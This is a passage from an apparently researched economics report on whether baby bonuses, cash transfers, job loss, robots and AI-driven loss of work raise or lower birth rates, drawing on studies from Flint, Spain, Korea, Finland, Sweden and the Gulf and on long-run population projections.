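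Flint, a poor industrial city in Michigan, launched the first baby bonus in the United States in January 2024. The programme, Rx Kids, pays $1,500 once a pregnancy passes 20 weeks and $500 a month for the baby's first year, or $7,500 in all. Hartley and Jaros counted 1,070 births in 2024, up 7.5% from an average of 995.3 over the previous three years. About 75 of the 1,070 births, or 7%, were therefore additional. Because the other 93% of the money went to families who would have had a baby anyway, each additional birth cost about $107,000 ($7,500 divided by 7%).

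This figure depends heavily on the baseline. Births had been falling slowly, from 1,004 to 998 to 984. Compared with the last of those years alone, there were 86 additional births, at a cost of about $93,000 each. Hartley and Jaros also tried extending a five-year downward trend, which gives 189 additional births at about $42,000 each. They preferred the three-year average because it was more cautious.

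Chance also matters in a city with only around 1,000 births a year, where the count would typically vary by about 30 even if nothing had changed. By a rough calculation, the true number of additional births could be anywhere from almost none to about 150. The researchers' year-by-year analysis finds a statistically significant jump in 2024, but their simplest regression doesn't. Only three cities in the main analysis had the programme, and with so few, standard methods tend to overstate certainty.

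The jump also seems too early for the programme to have caused all of it. A couple who first heard of the programme at its launch and conceived at once would have had their baby in about October. If all 75 additional births came from such couples, births in the last three months of the year would have had to rise by about 30%. Some couples may have heard about the money in 2023, and some women may have continued pregnancies they would otherwise have ended, which could have added births from about June. If neither happened, much of the rise must have had another cause.

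Pregnant women may have moved to Flint to qualify. The bonus is worth about a fifth of the city's median household income, and 75 women would be easy to miss among 85,000 residents. Hartley and Jaros looked for a matching drop in births in two neighbouring townships, but births there grew by 1.0% and 4.4%. The city and townships together had 6.0% more births than the year before. However, their comparison of neighbouring areas with the rest of Michigan is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 10%, and it would miss women who came from further away. Records of where mothers lived before they became pregnant would be a better test.

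### Spain's bonus, from start to finish

Spain provides better evidence because its bonus began and ended unexpectedly. In July 2007 the prime minister announced that the government would pay €2,500, about one and a half times average gross monthly pay, for every baby born from the start of that month. In May 2010, during the financial crisis, he announced that the payments would stop at the end of the year.

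González and Trommlerová (2023), in *Cash Transfers and Fertility*, used records of every birth and abortion in Spain from 2000 to 2017. They worked out when each announcement could first affect births, then looked for jumps from each province's trend at those dates. Fewer abortions after the July 2007 announcement would add births from December, while new conceptions would add them from the following April. The birth rate rose by 0.9% at the first date and another 1.7% at the second, or just under 3% in total. The abortion rate fell by about 7% in the weeks after the announcement.

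When the government announced the end of the bonus, births rose by a further 4% for three months, apparently because some women who were already pregnant decided against an abortion while they could still get the money. Births then fell by almost 6% in January 2011. González and Trommlerová measured this fall from the temporary peak at the end of 2010 and concluded that families reacted about twice as strongly to losing the bonus as to gaining it. But their estimates imply that births after the cancellation were only about 1.4% lower than in the main period of the bonus.

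Every region of Spain had the bonus, so the study relies on the assumption that nothing else caused a jump on the same dates. González and Trommlerová repeated the analysis with 20 sets of false dates, and none produced the same pattern. They also adjusted for unemployment, which rose from 6% to 27% among men between 2007 and 2013. The effect may have been short-lived, though, because the visible peak in births in 2008 lasted only about six months.

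The estimated cost is at least €63,400 per additional birth. This assumes none of the additional births would have happened later and uses a version of the analysis in which births rose by about 4.6%. With the main estimate of a 3% rise, the formula gives about €86,000.

Hartley and Jaros wrongly say the Spanish bonus had no effect on fertility. They cite a different study by the same two researchers, about infant health. It compared mothers who had received the €2,500 with mothers who had just missed it, and found that the money didn't affect whether they went on to have another child. Both groups could claim the bonus for their next baby, so they differed only in how much cash they already had. Together, the two studies suggest that €2,500 raised births when parents had to have a baby to get it, but not when they already had the money.

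### Quebec and Israel

When Quebec began paying parents for having children in 1988, it gave C$500 for a first or second child and C$3,000 over two years for a third. By 1992 the payment for a third child had risen to C$8,000 over five years. *Expand the Child Tax Credit* (Stone, 2025), a review for the Institute for Family Studies in the United States, lists the economist Kevin Milligan's estimates of the effect. Births rose by 4% for first children, about 10% for second children and 17% for third children, and by 5.5% overall. The increase was largest where the payment was largest, as would be expected if the money caused it.

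Hartley and Jaros cite an earlier calculation by Milligan that Quebec's scheme produced 93,000 additional births for C$1.4 billion, or about C$15,000 each. That estimate of the cost per birth is probably too low. Quebec had roughly 90,000 births a year, so 93,000 additional births over nine years would mean a rise of more than 12%. If births rose by 5.5%, each additional birth would have cost over C$30,000.

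Israel cut its child allowances in 2003. According to González and Trommlerová, Cohen, Dehejia and Romanov found that a 1% fall in the cost of a child raised births there by 0.5%. The equivalent figures are 0.2% for the start of the Spanish bonus and 0.1% for Quebec. At the Israeli rate, a government has to pay 1% of a child's cost for about 200 births to get one additional birth, so each additional birth costs it about twice as much as raising a child.

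### Local bonuses in South Korea and Switzerland

South Korea's local governments started paying baby bonuses in 2001, and every district had one by 2012. *Baby Bonus, Fertility, and Missing Women* (Kim, 2024) compared 222 districts that introduced bonuses at different times and in different amounts. First births rose by 5.0%, second births by 1.6% and third births by 4.6% after a district began paying for them. Kim estimates that the national total fertility rate in 2015 would have been 4.7% lower without the bonuses.

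The most convincing result is that a bonus for a second child raised only second births, and bonuses for first and third children followed the same pattern. A growing local economy or a general increase in the desire for children would probably have raised all three. Kim also found that districts with lower birth rates didn't adopt bonuses sooner, and concluded that families moving to generous districts didn't explain the increase.

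Surprisingly, these small payments had a measurable effect. Averaged over all districts in 2015, they were about ₩340,000 for a first child, ₩930,000 for a second and ₩2.66 million for a third. If half of all babies were first children and a tenth were third children, the average payment was about ₩800,000, or $700. If Kim is right, 95% of the babies would have been born anyway, and each additional birth would have cost only about $15,000. Hartley and Jaros cite an estimate, from a study of one Korean programme, that over 74% of spending went to births that would have happened anyway, so researchers don't agree even roughly on how many births were additional.

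In Switzerland, 11 of the 26 cantons introduced a birth payment in the past half-century, usually of about 1,000 to 2,000 francs. *Baby bonus in Switzerland* (Chuard and Chuard-Keller, 2021) compared these cantons with the others, using births from 1969 to 2017. Fertility was 5.5% higher in the year a payment began, stayed at about that level for three more years, and then returned close to normal. The estimate for the first year is not statistically significant by itself, but those for the second and fourth years are.

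Almost all of the Swiss increase came from mothers with citizenship of low- and middle-income countries. These mothers had about a tenth of the babies, so their births would have had to rise by around half to produce the whole effect. A bonus of 2,000 francs seems too small to cause so large a rise, and changes in immigration may have contributed. The average age of mothers at birth also fell by nearly six months when a bonus began, which suggests that some women had babies earlier.

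The table uses local currencies at the prices of the time. The formula above gives the costs for Israel, South Korea and Switzerland. The other costs are the researchers' own figures.

| Programme | Comparison | Payment | Change in births | Cost per additional birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, 1988–97 | Rest of Canada | C$500 to C$8,000 | +5.5%; third children +17% | C$15,000, probably too low |
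| Spain, 2007–10 | Jumps from trend at start and end | €2,500 | +3% at start; −6% at end, from a temporary peak | At least €63,400 |
| Israel, 2003 | Families affected differently by changes in allowances | Monthly allowance | +0.5% for a 1% fall in the cost of a child | About twice the cost of a child |
| South Korea, 2001–15 | Districts that began at different times | About ₩800,000 on average | Fertility 4.7% lower without the bonuses | About ₩17 million ($15,000) |
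| Switzerland, 1969–2017 | Cantons with and without a bonus | About 1,000 to 2,000 francs | +5.5%, fading after four years | 19,000 to 38,000 francs in the first year |
| Flint, 2024 | Previous three years | $7,500 | +7.5% | $107,000 |

### Optimists and sceptics

Lyman Stone, who wrote the Institute for Family Studies review, runs the institute's programme for raising birth rates and argues that cash works. He collected 58 estimates from 43 studies and converted each payment into a lump sum. For example, an allowance of $1,000 a year for 18 years is worth about $13,000 when the child is born, or 15% of American GDP per head. On average, a benefit worth 4% of GDP per head was associated with about 1% more births.

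The economist Leonard Lopoo takes the opposite view. In a newspaper article that Stone quotes, he argues that payments may persuade couples to have a child sooner, but that governments end up paying for children who would have been born anyway.

The two disagree mainly about whether the effect is worth the money, and less about its size. In the United States, 4% of GDP per head is about $3,400. If paying that for every baby turns 100 births into 101, each additional birth costs about $350,000. That cost, based on Stone's average, is more than three times the cost implied by the Flint estimate. Flint's bonus would have raised births by about 2% at Stone's average, rather than 7.5%.

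The estimates behind Stone's average also vary widely. Australia began paying A$3,000 for every baby in 2004, and the six estimates he lists for this bonus range from 1% to 12%. By the formula, each additional birth cost about A$300,000 at the lowest estimate and A$28,000 at the highest. The highest estimate is for Western Australia alone, according to *The Australian Baby Bonus Maternity Payment and Birth Characteristics in Western Australia*, and the state was having a mining boom at the time. Poor comparisons in the studies would make the average less reliable, and researchers who find no effect may be less likely to publish.

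Stone also analysed 17 countries that greatly increased family benefits between 2003 and 2018. Their fertility rose by 0.09 to 0.18 births per woman relative to other countries in his preferred versions of the analysis. Another version gives 0.59, but this falls to 0.14 when he allows each country its own long-term trend. He then compared each country with a weighted mix of similar ones. Fertility was clearly higher than in the mix in eight countries, lower in two, and not clearly different in seven. Among the 12 countries that the mix had matched well before the increase, it was higher in five, lower in two, and not clearly different in five. These results weakly support the claim that benefits raise births, and they are consistent with benefits often failing to do so.

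A baby bonus is meant to raise births, so a serious objection to it is that it also pays for births that would have happened anyway. This objection matters less for a universal income, which is meant to support everyone. If a scheme already includes children, these payments are part of its ordinary cost, and any additional births are a side effect that its funders need to forecast.

### Do parents end up with more children?

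Most of these studies measure births within a few years of a payment, so they can't tell whether families end up larger. Stone estimates that the effect on completed fertility is about a third of the short-run effect. Only three studies in his tables report both, and they don't agree:

| Payment | Short-run effect | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec, 1974 family allowances | +19% | −1% |
| Quebec, 1988–97 bonus | +9% | +2% |
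| United States, child tax benefits | +1% | +1% |

The two Canadian studies found that nearly all the additional births would have happened later anyway. Births followed a similar pattern under Alaska's dividend, which is also paid for infants.

Some evidence points to larger families. In Spain, births rose among women aged 35 to 39 and among mothers who already had two or more children. Both groups were probably near the end of childbearing, so González and Trommlerová think some of these babies would not otherwise have been born. But there was also a timing effect: the gap between first and second births shrank by two months among mothers in their early twenties. The bonus lasted only three and a half years, which is too short to tell whether younger women had more children or just had them earlier.

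Kim concludes that the Korean bonuses increased completed fertility, although an earlier study of the same bonuses was inconclusive on this. Most districts started paying after 2005 and Kim's data end in 2015, so many women who were in their twenties when payments began could still have had more children after 2015.

Stone's longest comparison is between the Czech Republic and Slovakia, which had the same family policies until they separated in 1993. Slovakia then cut its benefits further, while the Czech government raised them from 2005. Slovak women who turned 30 between 1980 and 1993 had 0.17 more children by age 40 than Czech women, but among those who turned 30 in 2013, Czechs had 0.14 more. This large reversal in actual family size happened even though Slovaks are more religious. But the comparison covers only two countries, and their economies and job markets also developed separately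 after 1993.

### Hungary, Poland and South Korea

Governments usually judge their policies by comparing birth rates before and after. Hungary, the most famous success story, offers tax exemptions, subsidised home loans and cash. Its fertility rate rose from 1.25 in 2012 to 1.52 in 2022, then fell through 2024 and into early 2025, even though the government had added more benefits. Stone credits the rise to the policies but says the fall doesn't count against them, because yearly rates are volatile. A sceptic could equally argue that the rise was the temporary change.

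Stone's better argument uses a measure of fertility that adjusts for changes in the timing of births. Between 2014 and 2023, it rose in only two of the about 30 countries in his sample, Hungary and Slovakia. This can't show that cash was responsible, because over the same years Hungarian unemployment fell sharply, marriage became more common, and the government introduced several policies one after another. Stone himself says the policy's start could reasonably be dated anywhere from 2012 to 2017, and how much of the rise came after the start depends on the date chosen.

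In 2016 Poland introduced a monthly child benefit. Stone values the payments over a whole childhood at 160% of one year's GDP per head. One study in his review estimates that the benefit raised births by 27%, but his own comparison with a mix of similar countries finds no clear effect. If the Polish birth rate would have changed without the benefit, a simple before-and-after comparison could support either conclusion, depending on which years it used.

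In South Korea, such comparisons can underestimate or overestimate the effect of birth bonuses. Kim's comparison between districts suggests that the bonuses slowed the fall in fertility, but the national figures alone would suggest that they failed or even did harm. Every district was paying a bonus by 2012, yet the total fertility rate was 0.98 in 2018 and 0.80 in 2025. The rate rebounded in 2026, reaching 0.9 in the third quarter, but national figures can't separate the effect of the money from other likely causes, such as the larger number of Koreans in their thirties.

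### The price of reaching replacement

To raise American fertility from 1.6 to 2.1, births would have to rise by 0.5 / 1.6, or about 31%. If each 1% takes a benefit worth 4% of GDP per head, which is Stone's average, the benefit has to be worth 125% of GDP per head, or about $108,000 per child. Paid over 18 years, that is about $8,300 a year. Stone gives a range of $7,000 to $9,000 a year and an extra cost to the government of perhaps $550 billion to $800 billion a year, which he considers unaffordable.

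About 24% of the babies would be additional (31 out of every 131), so each additional birth would cost around $450,000. The required payment changes a lot with the assumed response:

| Assumption | Value per child at birth | Payment per year |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest response in Stone's range | $75,000 | $5,700 |
| Stone's average | $108,000 | $8,300 |
| Weakest response in Stone's range | $192,000 | $14,800 |
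| Average response, but only a third of it lasts | $323,000 | $25,000 |

The last row matters most, because a country replaces itself only if women have more children over their lives. At Stone's own ratio of one-third, the extra cost would rise to $1.7–2.4 trillion a year.

Even these figures go far beyond the evidence. Only the Polish estimate in Stone's tables involves a benefit worth more than 125% of GDP per head, and its effect is smaller than his average predicts. Most of the others are for benefits worth less than a third of GDP per head, and extending a straight line from small payments is an unreliable way to predict the effect of large ones. The couples who respond to a small bonus are probably those who were already close to having a child, and persuading the rest could cost far more.

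The bonus needed to raise fertility to 2.1 children per woman depends heavily on how births are assumed to respond to larger payments. Kim estimates that in South Korea, a 10% larger bonus raised births by about 0.5%. Fertility was about 1.24 in 2015 and would have had to rise by 69% to reach 2.1. If each additional 10% of the original bonus added the same number of births, the bonus would have to be about 14 times larger, which is within Kim's own estimate of 10 to 16 times. But if each 10% increase over the latest amount raised births by 0.5%, an assumption that fits the data about equally well, the bonus would have to be thousands of times larger.

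A national payment of this size would also have effects that a small bonus doesn't. Taxes to pay for it could fall on the same young couples it was meant to help. Landlords and nurseries could raise their prices if every family had much more to spend. And if people got used to the money, as they may have in Switzerland and Alaska, the government would keep paying it after the effect on births had disappeared.

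### A child's share of a universal income

The universal income described earlier includes $10,000 a year for each child, which is more than the payment Stone thinks would bring the United States to replacement fertility. The payments for each child are worth about $130,000 at birth, or 150% of GDP per head. Stone's average implies 38% more births, which would raise the total fertility rate from 1.57 to about 2.2. If only a third of that increase lasted, the rate would settle at about 1.8. Neither figure is a reliable forecast, but they suggest that the payments for children could raise births much more than the adults' income, which would add only a few hundredths of a child per couple at the pooled lottery rate.

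The end of wages could make the same payment more effective. In the earlier example, a child costs parents $21,000 a year if they give up pay and $12,000 if they have no pay to lose. A payment of $10,000 covers 48% of the cost with wages and 83% without them. At the Spanish rate of response, births would rise by about 10% with wages and 17% without them. At the Israeli rate, they would rise by 24% and 42%.

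Economic growth, by contrast, would weaken the effect of a fixed payment. If AI tripled GDP per head and the payment stayed at $10,000, it would be worth only 50% of GDP per head, and Stone's average would predict a rise of about 13%. A payment that grew with the economy would keep its relative value, but it might not cover the same share of the cost of a child, because parents might spend more on each child as they got richer.

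## What happens to births when jobs disappear or resource income replaces wages

Lottery prizes, dividends and baby bonuses give people extra money while work is still available, but a post-labor economy would take the work away. A universal income would directly replace only the lost pay, and people who lose a job may also lose a career, some standing among friends and neighbours, and part of their appeal as a partner.

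### When a workplace closes

People who lose their jobs often differ from people who keep them, so comparing the two groups' birth rates can mislead. For instance, a woman who hopes to have a baby soon might choose an easier but less secure job. Economists get round this problem by studying workplace closures, in which everyone loses their job however well they did it.

*The Effect of Job Displacement on Couples' Fertility Decisions* (Huttunen and Kellokumpu, 2016) follows Finnish couples in which one partner was displaced from a job and compares them with similar couples. For every 100 women who lost their jobs, couples had three fewer children. When men lost their jobs, the number of children didn't change, even though family income fell more than when women lost theirs.

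The closures took place from 1991 to 1993, during a recession that raised Finnish unemployment from 3% to 17% in less than four years. In Huttunen and Kellokumpu's 2012 version of the study, women who had lost their jobs earned 22% less in the second year than similar women, a gap of €3,900 a year. Men earned 24% less, a gap of €6,500. By the eleventh year the gaps had narrowed to €1,300 for women and €2,500 for men.

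Huttunen and Kellokumpu conclude that lost income doesn't explain the fall in births, and the lottery results support this. If the income gaps narrowed steadily, the women lost about €30,000 each over 11 years, and the men about €50,000. At the pooled lottery rate, the women's loss would mean about a third of a child fewer per 100 women, compared with the three fewer the study found. The men's loss would mean about half a child fewer per 100 men. The job-loss study could not have detected such a small change, so its result for men doesn't rule out a small effect of income.

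Austrian women also had fewer children after losing their jobs. *Fertility and economic instability* (Del Bono, Winter-Ebmer and Weber, 2014) studied 6,431 women in white-collar jobs whose firms closed between 1990 and 1998. Over the next six years these women averaged 0.38 children, compared with 0.43 for women whose firms stayed open. Adjusting for age, past earnings and other differences reduces the gap to roughly 7%. This is within the 5–10% fall that Del Bono, Weber and Winter-Ebmer reported in *Clash of career and family*.

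More than two-thirds of the Austrian women went straight into another job. Del Bono and colleagues could therefore separate the effect of losing a job from the effect of being out of work. To do this, they used differences in how quickly women found new work across seasons, regions and industries. Losing the job lowered births, but unemployment afterwards had no clear further effect. The estimates for unemployment are imprecise, so it could still matter somewhat.

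### Why women wait

A woman who loses her job gives up less pay by having a baby, so based on the time-cost argument alone, we would expect more births. But she usually expects to work again, and a baby could make that harder. Employers may avoid hiring a pregnant woman or the mother of a small child, and her skills may go out of date while she is at home. Finland also based its parental allowance on the previous year's earnings, so a woman who had a baby soon after losing her job could get less than one who found new work first.

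Job loss reduced births more among women with better career prospects. In the 2012 version of the Finnish study, it led to about five fewer children per 100 highly educated women and had a much weaker effect on other women. The fall in births in Austria also seems to have been larger among women whose pay had been rising quickly, though that difference is uncertain.

Huttunen and Kellokumpu cite research in which less-educated white women in the United States had more babies when unemployment rose, while less-educated black women had fewer. One explanation is that the black women found it harder to borrow, so they had to wait to have children until they had more money.

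These career reasons for waiting would disappear if there were no jobs, so the Austrian and Finnish results are a poor guide to births in an economy without work. They may be a better guide to the years before that, when people who have lost their careers compete for the remaining jobs. If those years covered most of a woman's thirties, she might never have the children she had put off.

Births seem to rise when women can combine a job with children more easily. *Work from Home and Fertility* (Davis, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) compared American women aged 25 to 40 in different occupations and states. Where the share of job adverts offering work from home rose by 10 percentage points, yearly births rose by 4.5%. In a separate survey, women aged 20 to 39 planned 0.15 more children if they gained the option to work from home, and 0.10 fewer if they lost it.

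Evidence from home working suggests that the conflict between jobs and childcare holds births down. The end of work would remove that conflict and give women more time, but they would lose the careers and salaries they keep when they work from home. A universal income might be lower than those salaries.

### Booms and busts in men's work

In American studies of local booms, births rise when men earn more. In the 1970s, rising energy prices brought a boom to the Appalachian coalfields, where nearly all miners were men. Black, Kolesnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Are Children "Normal"?*, compared coal-mining areas with others nearby and found that births rose with men's incomes.

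The fracking boom of the 2000s also raised wages for men without degrees. Kearney and Wilson (2018), in *Male Earnings, Marriageable Men, and Nonmarital Fertility*, found that births to both married and unmarried parents rose in the affected areas, but marriage did not. They re-examined the coal boom for comparison and found that it had increased marriage, but had increased births only among married parents. They suggest that social norms had changed, so that by the 2000s couples with more money no longer felt they had to marry before having a child.

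Import competition had roughly the opposite effect. *When Work Disappears* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2019) studied parts of the United States where Chinese imports hurt local manufacturers between 1990 and 2014. Young men lost more work and pay than young women. Marriage and births both fell, and a larger share of mothers were unmarried.

| Local shock | Men's work | Marriage | Births |
|---|---|---|---|
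| Coal boom, 1970s | Higher pay | Rose | Rose within marriage |
| Fracking boom, 2000s | Higher pay | No clear change | Rose within and outside marriage |
| Chinese imports, 1990–2014 | Fewer jobs, lower pay | Fell | Fell; larger share outside marriage |

Schaller's *Booms, Busts, and Fertility* (2016) found that births rose when demand for men's labour grew and fell slightly when demand for women's labour grew. The finding for women fits the time-cost argument but seems to conflict with the Austrian and Finnish results. One likely reason is that a local boom or slump changes what many women could earn, including women with no career to protect, whereas the closure studies follow women who had been in steady jobs.

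These local studies can't separate the effect of a man's income from the effects of the other things a good job gives him. A miner whose pay doubles can afford a bigger family, but he also gains status relative to men in other trades and may become more attractive as a husband. Booms also attract young workers from elsewhere, as Alaska's pipeline did.

Births may also respond differently to men's job losses now. Adserà (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, notes that when men lost work in the past, higher teenage birth rates in some disadvantaged groups partly offset the fall in births. American teenagers now have so few babies that this is less likely to happen again.

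### Robots

Industrial robots are a closer precedent for AI, because the jobs they replace don't come back in a recovery. *Technological Change, Labour Markets and Family Behaviours in Sweden* (Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy, 2026) linked the records of several million Swedes from 1994 to 2017 to the number of robots in the sectors where they worked. On average, robots made little difference to births. The largest effect among people in work was on men's first births, which were 4% less frequent for each standard deviation increase in robot use.

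The average is small, but results differ by education. Each figure in the table is the change in the rate of first births or divorces associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in robot use in a person's sector.

| Outcome | Basic education | Middle | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First births, women | +1% | −3% | +3% |
| First births, men | −6% | −1% | +5% |
| Divorce, women | +5% | +3% | −14% |
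| Divorce, men | +6% | −5% | −12% |

Matysiak and colleagues attribute this pattern to robots affecting jobs differently. Graduates programmed and supervised the machines and often earned more, while people in routine jobs faced lower pay or less security. Matysiak and colleagues think these effects, which partly cancelled out, were too small to explain much of the fall in Sweden's total fertility rate from 1.98 in 2010 to 1.43 in 2024.

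Births fell more among people who no longer had a job. Among those whose last job was in a sector with one standard deviation more robots, women were 10% less likely to have a first child in a given period, and men 9% less likely. This happened in a country with generous public benefits, so a safety net may not fully make up for lost work. But the study can't show that robots caused the whole gap, because people who leave work and don't return may have poor health or other problems that also make them less likely to have children.

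Results from other countries are mixed. According to Matysiak and colleagues, parts of the United States with more robots had more divorces, fewer births within marriage and more outside it. *Robots Jobs and Optimal Fertility Timing* finds no significant overall effect of robots on when Europeans have children. In China, Yu, Zhang and Yan (2024) found fewer marriages and births in regions with more robots. They also found narrower gaps between men's and women's pay and employment in those regions, and suggest that women's higher status may explain the fall in marriages and births.

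Most people still had work after robots were introduced, and some became richer because of them. No group of workers would gain in this way once wages had almost disappeared, so the higher birth rates among Swedish graduates are weak evidence of what would happen to births in a post-labor economy.

### AI

AI may affect different people than the ones robots displaced. Adserà cites an International Monetary Fund report that found women and educated workers are more likely to hold jobs highly exposed to AI, though many could also benefit from using it. If AI displaced many educated women, it would affect the group whose births fell most after the Finnish closures.

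Adserà describes several ways in which AI could change births but doesn't estimate their size. Some would raise births, for example by reducing the domestic work that parents do. She cites a survey of 65 AI researchers in Japan and Britain, who expected machines to be able to do 39% of unpaid domestic work within a decade. The figure was 44% for time spent on housework but only 28% for time spent on care, so parents would still do most of the childcare. The Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?* argues that AI is more likely to lower births than to raise them.

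*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an economy in which AI raises births slightly by making households richer. The result depends on how easily firms can replace workers with AI, which economists measure with an elasticity of substitution. Wages and births rise in the model if this elasticity is below about 3 and fall if it is higher. The paper dismisses values above 3 as empirically implausible, but they may be the relevant ones for an economy in which machines do nearly all paid work, because firms there can replace people very easily. The model also doesn't include a universal income to make up for falling wages.

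### Citizens of the oil-rich Gulf

The Gulf states come closest to being whole societies that live on income from something other than their own labour. Oil and gas revenue pays for citizens' schools, health care, cheap fuel and housing support. Most employed citizens of Kuwait and Qatar have secure, well-paid state jobs, while migrants do most of the private sector's work. Some governments also pay citizens to start families. The United Arab Emirates gives grants to Emirati men who marry Emirati women, and Kuwait pays its citizens child allowances.

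National birth rates are misleading in Qatar and the Emirates because migrants make up nearly nine-tenths of the population. Many migrant women come to work for a few years and have their children elsewhere. The United Nations puts the total fertility rate of the Emirates at about 1.2, but Emirati citizens have around three children per woman.

Citizens' fertility has nevertheless fallen sharply. Omani women had around eight children each in the late 1980s and between three and four by about 2010. Saudi women had about seven around 1980 and now have fewer than three. These figures are approximate and come from different surveys, but the fall is far too large to be a measurement error.

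As births fell in the Gulf states, girls also stayed in school much longer, and in several of those states women came to outnumber men at university. Women who might once have married in their teens now often marry in their mid-twenties. Far fewer children died, which also tends to lower births. Because of these changes, the fall in births doesn't show that living on oil money made people want fewer children. Oil revenue paid for many of the schools and hospitals behind the changes, but rich countries already have both, so a universal income there would not have the same effect.

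Rising wealth alone doesn't explain the timing either. Saudi income per head roughly halved during the 1980s as oil revenue collapsed, and fertility was already falling. Births also fell steeply in Tunisia and Morocco, which had little or no oil wealth, and women there now have fewer children than Gulf citizens do. Oil money might therefore have kept Gulf births higher than they would otherwise have been, perhaps by letting families manage without a wife's wage. None of these comparisons can reliably establish what would have happened in the Gulf without oil.

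The Gulf shows that a generous state and secure incomes don't necessarily keep families very large. But it can't tell us what happens without work, because citizens usually have to hold a job to get a state salary. A government post also gives a man a title and a place in society, which a universal income would not.

### Lost income or lost status

If lost work reduces births mainly because people become poorer and less secure, a universal income could reverse most of the decline. Births rose with men's pay during the coal and fracking booms, which is consistent with this. Cesarini and colleagues compared their lottery results with studies of wages and jobs and found that earned and unearned money generally had effects in the same direction on marriage and births. In Sweden, marriage rose among male lottery winners, mostly those with below-average incomes.

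Lottery prizes have only small effects on births, which suggests that losing money should not reduce births by much either. Insecurity might matter more than the lost income, since a couple may put off a baby because they don't know what they will earn in five years. A reliable income for life would remove much of that worry.

The alternative explanation is that men without good jobs lose status and find it harder to attract a partner, which cash may not fix. Bulman and colleagues point out that better job prospects tend to raise marriage among men but not women, whereas lottery money raised it about equally for both. This suggests that a job affects marriage in ways money alone doesn't, though for women the difference could be that a good wage makes it easier to stay single or means losing more income if they leave work.

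Shourian (2025) estimates that a 10-point rise in the ratio of women's to men's potential wages lowered the average number of children by about 0.7. This seems too high. Women's full-time earnings in the United States have risen by about 20 points relative to men's since 1980, which at that rate would have meant about 1.4 fewer children per woman, but the total fertility rate fell by only about 0.3. Even a much smaller effect would matter for a universal income, because equal payments would end any remaining advantage that men have in pay.

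Status also depends on what other people have. The studies of closures, imports and robots all follow people who lost work while most of their neighbours kept theirs. Joblessness would not set a man apart if nobody had a job. Equal incomes would also do most for the poorest men, who are the least likely to marry today. People might still compete for partners through looks, charm, family wealth or fame, and it is hard to say whether more or fewer would end up in couples.

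The two explanations therefore suggest different effects on births at different stages. While some people still have good jobs, a universal income would keep those who lose theirs out of poverty, but they would still compare themselves with those who keep them and might have fewer children. After almost everyone had stopped working, that comparison would matter much less, and births could start to rise because parents would give up less paid work to raise children.

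Both explanations may also overstate the role of work. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, argue that births have fallen in rich countries mainly because parenthood has become less central to adult life, as norms changed and people found more ways to spend their time and money. If they are right, many people who no longer had to work would spend the time on something other than raising children, even with a secure income and a willing partner.

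## Population projections and inherited differences in family size

Even Alaska's dividend has existed for less than two generations, so claims about population in 2100 or later have to come from projections. These depend heavily on assumptions about how many children people who haven't been born yet will have.

### The United Nations and its rivals

The UN Population Division expects the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% in its estimate a decade earlier.

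The forecast assumes that fertility will partly recover in countries where it is now very low. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, describe the model behind the UN's 2017 projections. Once a country has completed its long fall in fertility, the model moves its rate towards a long-run average:

next rate = average + ρ × (current rate − average) + chance

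ρ is the share of the gap that remains after each five-year step. For example, if a country's average is 1.75 and ρ is 0.9, a rate of 1.2 rises to about 1.56 in 50 years. The estimates of these numbers come from only 21 countries that had reached this stage.

The UN assumes that fertility will rebound because greater gender equality and better opportunities for young people will make it easier to have children. In *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think*, Pielke quotes the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde as saying that the assumed rebound "does not make a lot of sense", with South Korea as one of the examples. South Korea's recent rebound weakly supports the UN's assumption, since couples may only have delayed some of those births.

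The newest rival to the UN's projection comes from Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*. According to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (2026), they found that fertility was still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories and had clearly levelled off in none. In their model, the world's population peaks about 30 years earlier than in the UN's. In an older rival projection, *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories*, Vollset, Goren and colleagues (2020) tie fertility to women's schooling and access to contraception, so births keep falling as both improve. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes a projection from a research institute near Vienna that is close to the UN's until 2100.

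| Projection | Peak year | Population at peak | Fertility assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 2024 | Mid-2080s | 10.3 billion | Partial recovery where it is very low |
| IIASA, 2026 | About 2080 | About 10.2 billion | Every country moves towards 1.75 |
| Vollset and colleagues, 2020 | 2064 | 9.7 billion | Falls as schooling and contraception spread |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026 | 2056 | About 9 billion | No country's trend has clearly levelled off |

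The UN projects a world population of 10.2 billion in 2100, IIASA projects about 10 billion, and Vollset and colleagues project 8.8 billion. The gaps are modest because many of the people who will be alive then, or their parents, are already alive.

The projections diverge much more after 2100. IIASA's central scenario falls to 4.2 billion by 2300, and its other scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. A statistical projection described in Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?* has a middle estimate of 7.5 billion for the same year.

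Over such long periods, even a small effect of a universal income on births would matter if it lasted. The lottery studies suggested about 0.04 more children per couple. If that raised fertility from 1.75 to 1.79 children per woman starting in 2100, the world's population in 2300 would be about 16% larger, or 4.9 billion instead of 4.2 billion. An effect of 0.1 children, as in the Alaskan cohort that responded most, would make it about 45% larger. Neither effect would stop the population from declining, and in Alaska the effect seems to have faded in later cohorts.

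### Why decline could last

Geruso and Spears conclude that low fertility will probably persist, mainly because no country has durably reversed it. The economics blog post *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026) sets out their evidence. Completed fertility has fallen below 1.9 children per woman in 24 countries with good birth records, and no later cohort in any of them has returned to 2.1. Romania banned abortion and made modern contraception almost unobtainable. Yearly births rose briefly, but women did not end up with more children.

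Geruso and Spears point out that any steady fertility rate below two children per woman would make the population shrink indefinitely. The world's 115 richest countries average 1.5. At that rate, each generation is 44% smaller than the one two generations before it. No obvious force would make fertility settle at replacement level, which Weil (2024) calls "neither natural nor optimal nor likely" in the paper's title.

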